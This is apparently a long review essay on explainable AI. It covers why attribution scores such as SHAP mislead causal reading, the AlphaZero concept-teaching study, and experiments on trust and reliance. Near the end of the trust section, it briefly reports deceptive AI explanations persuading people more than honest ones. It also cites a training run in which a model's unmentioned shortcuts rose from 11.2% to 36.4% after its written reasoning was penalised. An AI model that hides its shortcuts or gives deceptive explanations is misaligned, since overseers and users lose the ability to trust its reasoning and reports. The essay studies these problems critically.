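Even the best possible model can mislead someone looking for causes. Suppose Z is a customer's financial strain, X is the number of times they call the bank's helpline, and Y is the number of payments they miss, each measured as a difference from its average. The bank records calls and missed payments, but not strain. Let Z have variance 1, X = Z + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1, and Y = 2Z. Strain increases both calls and missed payments, but calling has no effect on missed payments. Z is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y vary together.

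The best linear prediction of Y from X has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 2 × 1 = 2 and the variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1. For a customer who makes three more calls than average, the model predicts three more missed payments than average. X is the only input, so feature attribution assigns the whole difference to X.

Suppose the bank blocks some of the calls. This changes X but not Z, so customers miss as many payments as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x rather than observing it. Here E[Y | do(X = x)] = 0 for every x, although the model's prediction rises by 1 with each call. The attribution is perfectly faithful, and no linear model based on X could predict better, so neither a better explanation method nor more data of the same kind would fix the problem.

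Adding strain to the model's inputs changes the scores. The best prediction is now 2Z, and the model doesn't use calls, so the version of SHAP that swaps values into the model gives X a score of zero. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) analyses another version, which measures how much each new piece of information changes the expected outcome. If Z and N are normally distributed, learning X first changes the expectation by x, while learning it after Z changes nothing, so X gets an average score of x/2. Depending on the inputs and the method, calls can get all the credit, half of it or none, even though calling never affects payments.

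The bank also couldn't discover the mistake by studying its records of X and Y more closely. If Z and N follow bell curves, the records would look the same in a world where each call does cause a missed payment, with Y = X + M and M as independent noise of variance 2. Both worlds have the same variances, covariance and best prediction, but blocking calls would help only in the second.

### Other ways in which scores mislead

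Confounding is only one source of error. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP scores with true causal effects in five small simulated systems. An input that caused the outcome indirectly got a low score because the model relied on the intermediate step. In lending, losing a job may lead to default by reducing income, but a model that already has the applicant's income might hardly use the job loss. Inputs that resulted from the outcome got high scores. Letters from a debt collector might identify defaulters very well, but the bank couldn't undo a default by stopping the letters. A SHAP score, high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether an input affects the outcome.

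Martin and Haufe give an example in which the score has a misleading sign. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified formula, G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U, where G is the glucose level, C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast doesn't affect whether they do.

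Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the formula gives an average of 93 for a healthy patient and 133 for one with diabetes, so the probability of diabetes is over 99%. After 110 grams, a healthy patient would average 129, and the probability falls below 0.1%. A good model must account for breakfast, and Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, correctly show that more carbohydrate lowers the predicted probability. Someone who mistook this for a causal effect would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

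This happens because glucose has two causes, and a high reading is weaker evidence of one when the other is present. Researchers can avoid the error by considering each input separately, but they then miss information that inputs carry jointly. If an outcome depends on whether two coins match, for example, neither coin predicts it alone. Martin and Haufe instead modify the Shapley calculation so that it treats the other inputs as if someone had set their values. Breakfast then gets no credit for predicting diabetes, but researchers must already know what causes what.

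These problems also occur in applied research. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes a case in which personnel had substantial importance in models of energy use, though it was only confounded with size and had no causal link to energy. The models did well on test data but poorly on questions about what would happen if something changed. When the researchers trained them to follow a causal diagram, personnel disappeared from the SHAP results. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* reports that medical papers often describe important inputs as causes of disease, sometimes without their authors noticing.

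Some researchers explicitly guard against this. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing that factor would change the chance of a birth. Such warnings are useful, but readers may still treat a ranked list of factors as a list of things to change. In Jin and colleagues' study, some of the people who saw explanations of a diabetes prediction did this.

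### What would justify a causal reading

The most direct remedy is an experiment. If the bank blocked calls for a random half of its customers, financial strain would be about equal in both groups, and the difference in missed payments would estimate the effect of calling. To find out whether charging higher interest helps people repay, as the scores for the LendingClub model might suggest, the economist would need a bank to assign different rates at random to similar applicants, which it might reasonably refuse to do.

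Without an experiment, she can adjust for the confounder if she has measured it. For each level of strain, she looks at how missed payments vary with calls, then averages the results over all customers. In the example, E[Y | X = x, Z] = 2Z whatever x is, and the average of 2Z is zero, which is the correct effect. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the partial dependence plot, a common explanation method, performs the same calculation. It varies one input while averaging the model's predictions over the observed values of the others. If the model has both calls and strain as inputs, the plot for calls is flat. If the model has only calls, the plot has a slope of 1 and doesn't show that an input is missing.

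Reading such a plot causally therefore requires knowing that the other inputs block every route by which a common cause could connect X and Y, and that X affects none of them. The model also has to predict well. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two other situations in which explaining a model can reveal causes. In one, the inputs all cause the outcome and have no causal connections with each other. In the other, researchers have data from interventions and train the model to predict accurately across them.

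*CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal alternative to SHAP scores, lists the assumptions behind a causal score more generally. For the effect of loan size on default, they would be roughly these:

- The change is well defined. "Lend 7,000 instead of 10,000" is clear, whereas "reduce financial strain" could mean many different things.
- People who chose a loan of 7,000 had the same outcome that they would have had if the bank had assigned them that amount.
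- Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those with large and small loans are otherwise comparable.
- Every kind of applicant under study sometimes gets a large loan and sometimes a small one.
- The analyst has specified whether one person's loan can affect another person's repayment.

The third assumption is usually the hardest to defend, because applicants know things about themselves that the bank doesn't record. *CAS* makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't guarantee that they hold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers who use attribution rarely state the assumptions a causal reading would need, and that these assumptions hold even less often.

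Flaxman and colleagues try to estimate causal effects directly from a table of data. They simulated many systems whose causal effects they could calculate, then trained a neural network to predict those effects from the simulated tables. On 200 new systems from each of 11 families, the correlation between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. The network scored lowest on linear systems with hidden confounders, where ordinary correlations between inputs and outcome achieved 0.60. On linear systems without hidden confounders, the network achieved 0.95 and ordinary correlations 0.62.

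These results are good, but the test systems resembled the training systems. Flaxman and colleagues also prove that when several causal stories fit a table equally well, the ideal version of their method averages the effects they imply, weighted by how common each story was in training. In the helpline example, each call adds one missed payment under one story and none under the other. If training had included only these two stories, equally often, the method would estimate an effect of half a missed payment per call, which is wrong under both.

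### Causes of an output and causes in the world

Changing X causes the helpline model's prediction to change, and its engineers can verify this in seconds by altering the input and running the model again. A counterfactual explanation describes the result of such an experiment, and it can be completely correct about the model but still be wrong about customers. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that many papers about causality in XAI study only effects on the model's prediction.

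Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that all XAI questions are causal, and that researchers disagree so much because they rarely look for the causal model that would settle the question. Karimi proves that the true causal model is enough to answer six typical questions about data, models and decisions. This theorem is less informative than it sounds, because Karimi defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives. The theorem also assumes no unmeasured common causes, which is often in doubt.

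The same paper more usefully distinguishes questions about the world, the model and a decision. A question about the world might be why most successful applicants are male, while one about the model might be how the network uses its inputs. Researchers can inspect every calculation in the model, although a large network has too many for anyone to follow. A question about a decision might be how an applicant could reverse a rejection.

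People with different goals therefore need to know different causes. If a lending model penalised applicants for calling the helpline, an applicant given that explanation could get her loan by calling less, though she would be no more likely to repay it. The same explanation would mislead an economist who wanted to reduce default. It might eventually hurt the bank too, because if many applicants called less, the number of calls would no longer indicate who was under strain.

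### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess avoids some of these difficulties because its rules are fully known and anyone can play a different move to see where it leads. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human chess concepts could be predicted from activity inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

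AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity that separated the continuation AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. They chose the vector v whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values while satisfying v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity for the preferred continuation and a worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Each vector was a candidate concept, and positions that satisfied its inequalities served as examples of it.

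Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, could learn it from some examples and apply it to others. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates while choosing a student that didn't already know the concept. They then kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

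Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles for each. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
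|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

The journal article lists the fourth player's later score as 7 out of 15. But its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16, as does the later score of 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which Black can drive it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. A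 grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which appears to be too small. Given how many scores rose, fell or stayed the same, the standard error across concepts would be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still fairly good evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were correct.

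The cause of the improvement is less clear, because no comparison group of grandmasters studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues made that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but a program may learn differently from a grandmaster. They acknowledge that the players may have just become more willing to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The study shows an immediate gain on new puzzles, but it didn't test the players again weeks later to see whether the gain lasted.

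The grandmasters received example positions and lines of play, much as in ordinary chess training. Analysis of AlphaZero's network helped choose the examples, but the players had to work out what the examples had in common. Doing so is closer to self-explanation than to reading a list of scores, and may be part of why the training worked.

### Discoveries in mathematics and fluid flow

In an earlier case, attribution helped mathematicians decide what to prove. For *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a number defined algebraically, using geometric measurements of the knot. Its predictions were accurate enough to suggest that the signature and the measurements were related. Attribution showed that three measurements mattered most to the predictions, and the mathematicians combined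 these into a new quantity they called the slope. They conjectured a formula relating the slope to the signature, found counterexamples, and proved a revised version.

The proof doesn't depend on the network or the attribution scores, so unfaithful scores would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time but would not have led to a false theorem. The mathematicians also didn't need any causal assumptions, since the theorem is about a mathematical relationship. These conditions favour attribution, because the explanation only has to suggest a promising idea, which a much more reliable method can then check.

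In engineering, a physical test can replace the proof. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe work on reducing drag in turbulent flow using a controller that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Researchers used a version of SHAP to find the flow structures that mattered most for a model's predictions, then rewarded the controller for weakening them. According to Vinuesa and colleagues, this worked better than rewarding it for reducing drag directly, because it addressed the cause of the drag rather than the symptom.

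This test involves an intervention, so it is better evidence about causes than a SHAP score alone. But the new reward might also have helped by giving the controller more frequent or more precise feedback. Comparing it with an equally detailed reward based on other structures would help separate the two explanations. Vinuesa and colleagues give no figures for the improvement, so its size is hard to judge.

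In laboratory science, a comparable test often requires further experiments. *Artificial Intelligence Drives Advances in Multi-Omics Analysis and Precision Medicine for Sepsis* recommends using attribution scores to choose which genes, proteins or pathways to investigate next, because the scores mostly reflect statistical associations. This use is more modest than inferring causes from the scores, and scientists could measure its success by checking whether highly ranked candidates pass later experiments more often than candidates that experts chose without the scores.

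### Learning from AI systems, and the risk of false knowledge

Vinuesa and colleagues want scientists to learn from AI systems that outperform them, and propose doing so in three areas. For discovery, they favour methods that find simple equations or a few variables that describe a system. For example, a network might reduce a video of a swinging pendulum to its angle and speed, and another method could then find an equation for how they change. For optimisation, they would use explanations to find where an intervention would help most, as in the work on drag. For certification, engineers would check whether the reasons for a model's outputs are consistent with known physics, such as conservation of energy.

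Vinuesa and colleagues also propose a system that would do much of this on its own. A large model would learn how air or water flows around many different shapes, and an agent based on language models would choose new conditions to explore. Causal analysis would look for mechanisms in the model's compressed description of the flow, and SHAP would connect them to physical regions that engineers could recognise. Parts of the proposal assume what an explanation would have to establish. For example, they sometimes describe SHAP as identifying causal importance in the physical flow, but a SHAP score by itself only shows how much an input contributes to the model's prediction.

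Vinuesa and colleagues' examples of discovery also support readable models more than post-hoc explanation. They report that simple equations learned from data have produced new models of turbulence and plasmas. Scientists can read and test such an equation without SHAP to interpret it. An equation that fits past data can still be causally wrong, but scientists can at least see what it predicts under new conditions.

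*AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of short papers on AI in science. Its contribution on XAI lists false or misleading knowledge as a possible result of explaining scientific models. The contribution's contact author is Mengaldo, so it is not independent of the 2026 proposal. It argues that explanations should be causal, accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts, and that scientists frequently don't check whether they are, even though results can vary with small changes to the input or between methods.

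Requiring experts to understand an explanation could hinder discovery if researchers apply the requirement too strictly, for the same reason that checking explanations against expert knowledge can. It could also let through a false explanation that fits the concepts experts already use. Schut and colleagues make a related criticism of research that looks only for human concepts inside AI systems, since it can't find anything people don't already know. It would be better to let an explanation be surprising at first, if someone then tests it.

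These cases don't show how often explanations lead to discoveries, because they are selected successes. Teams have little reason to write a paper about attribution scores that led to no discovery. The chess study is unusually informative because it reports how many candidate concepts the researchers discarded and how many of the remaining ones players failed to learn. To estimate the rate of discovery, researchers would have to record every hypothesis they take from an explanation before they test it.

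### Whether discovery is a form of learning

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty's distinction between knowledge discovery and learning goals is clearer when framed in terms of who learns. A scientific field learns something when a new claim survives checks that other people can repeat, while a person learns something when they can later do or explain what they couldn't before. The three cases show that these two kinds of learning require different tests.

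| Case | What people took from the model | What they did with it | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Example positions and continuations | Studied them and solved new puzzles | Agreement with AlphaZero's moves |
| Knots | The measurements that mattered most | Formed, revised and proved a conjecture | A mathematical proof |
| Turbulent flow | The structures that mattered most | Changed the reward for a controller | Reduction in drag |

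The chess study measured individual learning. It provides weaker evidence that the concepts were also new to the field, because a concept missing from a sample of human games may still be known to some players. The work on knots added a theorem to mathematics but didn't test whether anyone had become a better mathematician. The work on drag improved the controller, and that improvement doesn't depend on any engineer remembering the reason for it.

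A field can also gain knowledge that few people in it learn. The trainee loan officer usually needs to learn what experienced officers already know, so a discovery about default would help her only if someone taught it to her. Evidence from grandmasters may not carry over to her, because they already knew so much chess that they could recognise a new idea in a few positions. Experiments with ordinary users are a better guide to what she would learn.

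Discovery is also hard to reconcile with naming a learning goal in advance, because nobody can name a fact before discovering it. Researchers can still name the question and the result that would count as an answer. Schut and colleagues did something similar when they decided that players should solve new puzzles from the same concept, even though they could describe the concepts only roughly.

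## Experiments on trust and reliance

It can take years to establish that an explanation led to a discovery, but researchers can test in a single session whether it made people trust a system. Trust is also one of the most common goals in the literature, so there are many such experiments. Some researchers consider an explanation successful if people trust the system more, and others only if people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

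The aims of increasing trust and increasing trustworthiness can conflict, because a bank can raise its loan officers' trust in a model without making the model more trustworthy. An explanation serves trustworthiness only if it helps someone improve the model or find out how much trust it deserves. If the model is bad, such an explanation should lower trust, and a researcher who looks only for higher trust would record that as a failure.

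### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest measure of trust is a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements about, for example, the system's reliability. Researchers can also record how often people accept the AI's advice or change their own answer to match it. To measure appropriate reliance, they also need to know which advice was right, so they can count separately how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

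Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts every answer. A second, careful user accepts 75 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A third user is sceptical but can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so she rejects 20 answers at random, and on average 16 of those are right.

| | Accepts everything | Careful | Rejects 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
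| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 75 | 64 |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 20 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Final score | 80 | 90 | 68 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 20% | 6% | 20% |

The careful user gets the best score, but she agrees with the AI less often than the user who accepts everything. She may also report less trust, since she has caught the AI making 15 mistakes. If each user had seen a different explanation, a researcher who measured only trust or agreement would probably prefer the one that led the user to accept everything. Agreement also doesn't distinguish the careful user from the one who rejects answers at random, although their scores are 22 points apart.

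### Trust questionnaires

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.22. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text. "Weak" is more accurate, because a correlation of 0.20 means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

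Even that figure may overstate the effect of explanations on trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. In some of them, the same people probably rated both how understandable the system was and how much they trusted it, so those who simply liked the system would have rated it highly on both. The correlation also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers focus on making systems trustworthy, which they can control, instead of influencing people's attitudes.

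Individual experiments vary more than the average suggests. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three formats (rules, visuals and ordinary language) for explaining Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. It reports higher total trust scores for all three. Rules raised scores on five of the questionnaire's six subscales, visuals on three and language on one. Familiarity was among the scores that rose, though people may find any system more familiar the longer they use it.

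In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants played a game with AI systems of different quality. They accepted even the less accurate system more readily if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The paper presents this kind of control as a way to match people's confidence to the system's competence. That may be right if challenging the system helped participants catch its errors, but greater acceptance of a worse system could equally be misplaced trust, and self-reported trust can't show which it was.

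An older experiment found no such benefit. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, with accuracies of about 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of them, and lowered it for the most accurate one. The researchers also observed whether people changed their own labels after seeing the system's predictions. By that measure, trust was highest for the 76% classifier with explanations that reflected how it worked, and mistrust was highest for the same classifier with random explanations. The quality of the explanations therefore affected people's behaviour in a way that did not show in their questionnaire answers.

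### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation can raise trust without containing any information. Researchers call such explanations placebic. For example, a bank might explain a prediction by saying "the model predicts default because the applicant's data indicate a high risk of default".

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments on empty explanations. In one, both real and empty explanations made people consider a system that recommended healthy choices more trustworthy. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. But a further experiment found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

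These results make many positive findings hard to interpret. If an experiment finds more trust with SHAP scores than with no explanation, the scores may have told people something useful, or people may just have been reassured to see an explanation. A third group given an empty explanation would help separate these possibilities, but *Beyond Satisfaction* notes that XAI researchers seldom include one.

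Misleading explanations can do more harm, because they give people a specific reason to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. *How do I fool you?* (2019) asked 41 experts in the relevant field whether they trusted a model. Some saw how the model worked, while others saw only one of three explanations. Two of the explanations led people to trust the model, although those who saw its workings found it untrustworthy. Trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Bordt and colleagues warned that a bank could choose an explanation that leaves out suspicious inputs, and this experiment suggests that such an explanation would mislead even experts.

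Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, which makes misleading explanations easy to produce. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive systems with explanations persuaded people more than honest systems did. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people's trust was nearly as high when a wrong answer came with a misleading explanation as when they saw an honest explanation.

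*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the user judged it to be right, which is more informative than a trust score. In the last row of the table above, this probability is 20% for the user who accepts everything and 6% for the careful user. Participants had a stake in judging the answers correctly, so they had a reason to read the explanations. One format, labelled E+, led to a very high rate of false trust, while a format that presented both the merits and demerits of an answer led to the lowest. With only 25 people per format, the exact ranking is uncertain, but it makes sense that people notice more errors when they are shown an answer's weaknesses.

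False trust has the advantage that people can't reduce it by rejecting answers at random, but it doesn't measure under-reliance. If 80 answers were right, a user who accepted one of them and rejected everything else would have no false trust, but would have rejected 79 right answers. Researchers therefore need to report under-reliance as well.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) studied how explanations change people's judgements of trustworthiness when language models retrieve documents before answering. Participants compared pairs of responses in which one was objectively better. Even though the models had looked up sources, participants did not always judge the better response more trustworthy.

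The reasoning that a model writes for itself can also mislead people who rely on it, even when it is readable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

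A bank should care more about how good its officers' decisions are than about how much they trust the model. Two papers from 2021 helped turn attention to the quality of decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, found that people were better at predicting the outputs of a simple model whose workings they could see, but no better at noticing its large mistakes.

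In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combined performance can therefore be compared with the person's or with the AI's, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. If the user who accepts everything would have scored 70 alone, the AI has improved her score by 10 points, but she has added nothing to the AI's 80. The careful user's 90 would be higher than either could score alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

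The table shows the average results as g, the difference measured in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. It also includes an update covering generative AI such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*).

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
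| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Association with explanations | No significant difference in either comparison | Larger gains over people alone |

In a 2024 analysis, people usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to them and more to who does which part of the task.

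That advice goes somewhat further than the evidence. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and this one comes from comparing separate experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems. The analysis also groups all explanations together, so the effects of useful and harmful kinds could cancel out. It is still strong evidence that adding just any explanation won't reliably make a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone.

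Relative ability mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

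Vaccaro and colleagues think this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. The trainee loan officer is probably worse than the model at judging applications, so although its advice would help her, the bank might get better predictions by using the model alone. For her to improve on the model's predictions, an explanation would have to show her which ones are wrong, and she may not know enough about lending to recognise a bad reason.

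In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. Even if explanations caused the gains, they may not have helped people spot the AI's errors. Suppose a person who scores 70 alone ignores an AI that scores 80. If an explanation then persuades her to accept all the AI's answers, her score rises to 80, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI scored below 70, accepting all its answers would lower her score.

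Comparing the combination with the AI alone would help identify such cases, but only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis allow that comparison. AI agents carried out nearly all of the analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a separate AI agent found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

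The quality of the experiments is probably a bigger concern. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) describes reading hundreds of papers. Few were preregistered, many had small samples, and less than 10% had public data. This is one reader's impression, not a systematic count, but the meta-analyses give it some support. In both, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, as we would expect if researchers often left disappointing results unpublished. There were no clear signs of this bias in either analysis when the comparison was with the better of the person or the AI working alone, so the poor results there are harder to dismiss.

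### Whether participants could have done better

When people follow wrong advice, researchers often conclude that they rely on AI too much. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object that many participants had no way to know when the advice was wrong. They argue that researchers should compare people's decisions with the best decision a perfectly rational person could make from the same information. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain is not a mistake, even if it doesn't rain.

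Under the usual definition, reliance is appropriate when users accept advice that turns out to be right and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example, the best strategy is to accept all 100 answers if nothing on the screen distinguishes the 20 wrong ones. A researcher would count 20 cases of over-reliance, but a user who responded by rejecting 20 answers at random would lose 12 points on average.

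Hullman and colleagues list what participants need to know: the possible outcomes, the choices available, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about how the advice relates to the outcomes to work out the probability of each outcome. They illustrate the last requirement with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of 20 flights and a prediction of whether each will be delayed. They know that the model is right 80% of the time, and they lose $0.50 whenever they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that isn't. But nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or whether their decisions were right.

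The missing number matters because participants can't work out from the stated accuracy alone whether to follow the model's warnings. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, so its accuracy is 80% however many flights are delayed, and that participants have no other useful information. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, the model correctly warns about eight of them but wrongly warns about 18 of the 90 punctual flights. Only eight of its 26 warnings are right, or 31%, so participants should ignore them all and book. If 50 flights in 100 are delayed, 40 of its 50 warnings are right, and participants should follow them.

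Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021 to find out how common the problem is. Their criteria applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. A participant paid a flat fee, for example, has little reason to study an explanation carefully, so her poor decisions may be due more to the payment than to the explanation.

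Loan officers don't get complete information either, which is a possible defence of these experiments. Hullman and colleagues reply that people at work have goals and experience that participants don't acquire just because a task resembles a real job. An officer may know from years of lending roughly how many applicants default, but a participant recruited online has to guess. If she guesses wrongly, the researchers are partly testing whether her prior beliefs happen to match their data.

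The objection doesn't invalidate a properly randomised comparison between groups. If people who see an explanation accept more wrong advice than people who don't, the explanation caused the difference, even if neither group knew enough to make the best decisions. But the researchers can't conclude that people are inherently bad at using explanations, or that the same explanation would fail with officers who could check it. The objection is also a weak defence of using explanations to raise trust, since empty and misleading explanations can raise it too.

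Participants could learn when to rely on an AI if they found out the correct answer after each case. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 papers to see whether this feedback was associated with better results.

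## Experiments on what people learn from AI explanations

Researchers told at least some participants the correct answer after each decision, a practice known as outcome feedback, in only 10 of the 74 papers. Berger and colleagues found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand.

The table compares people working with AI against the better of the two alone, so a positive g means that the combination beat both.

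| | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All experiments, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People working with an AI did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone when they got explanations without feedback. They did better than either alone when they got explanations with feedback, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

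That is plausible, but none of the researchers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the analysis compares different experiments. The 24 effect sizes for explanations with feedback come from at most ten papers, whose tasks may have been unusually easy to learn. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other features of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the results never changed. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

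Feedback could also raise g from below zero to zero just by persuading people to accept all the output of an AI that outperforms them. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time when they had useful information to learn from.

### Testing people after removing the AI

These results all come from people who could still see the AI's advice. To measure what people have learned, researchers test them without AI, let them work with it for a while, then test them again without it on new cases.

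Accuracy with AI support can't replace a final test without it. Suppose a trainee loan officer judges 60 out of 100 applications correctly on her own. She then accepts every prediction from a model that is right 80 times in 100, so she scores 80. When the bank removes the model, she scores 60 again. Another trainee also starts at 60, but she makes her own judgement first and often sticks to it. She scores 72 with the model and 70 afterwards without it. Only the second trainee learned to judge applications better, although she scored lower than the first while using the model.

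People improve at most tasks through practice, so some participants have to do the same cases without AI. Another group needs to get the AI's advice without an explanation, to separate the effects of the two. Changes to the screen can also affect performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant in a side panel, then lost it for the last three problems. The 318 people in the comparison group had a panel of worked solutions that disappeared at the same point, so the sudden loss of a panel couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

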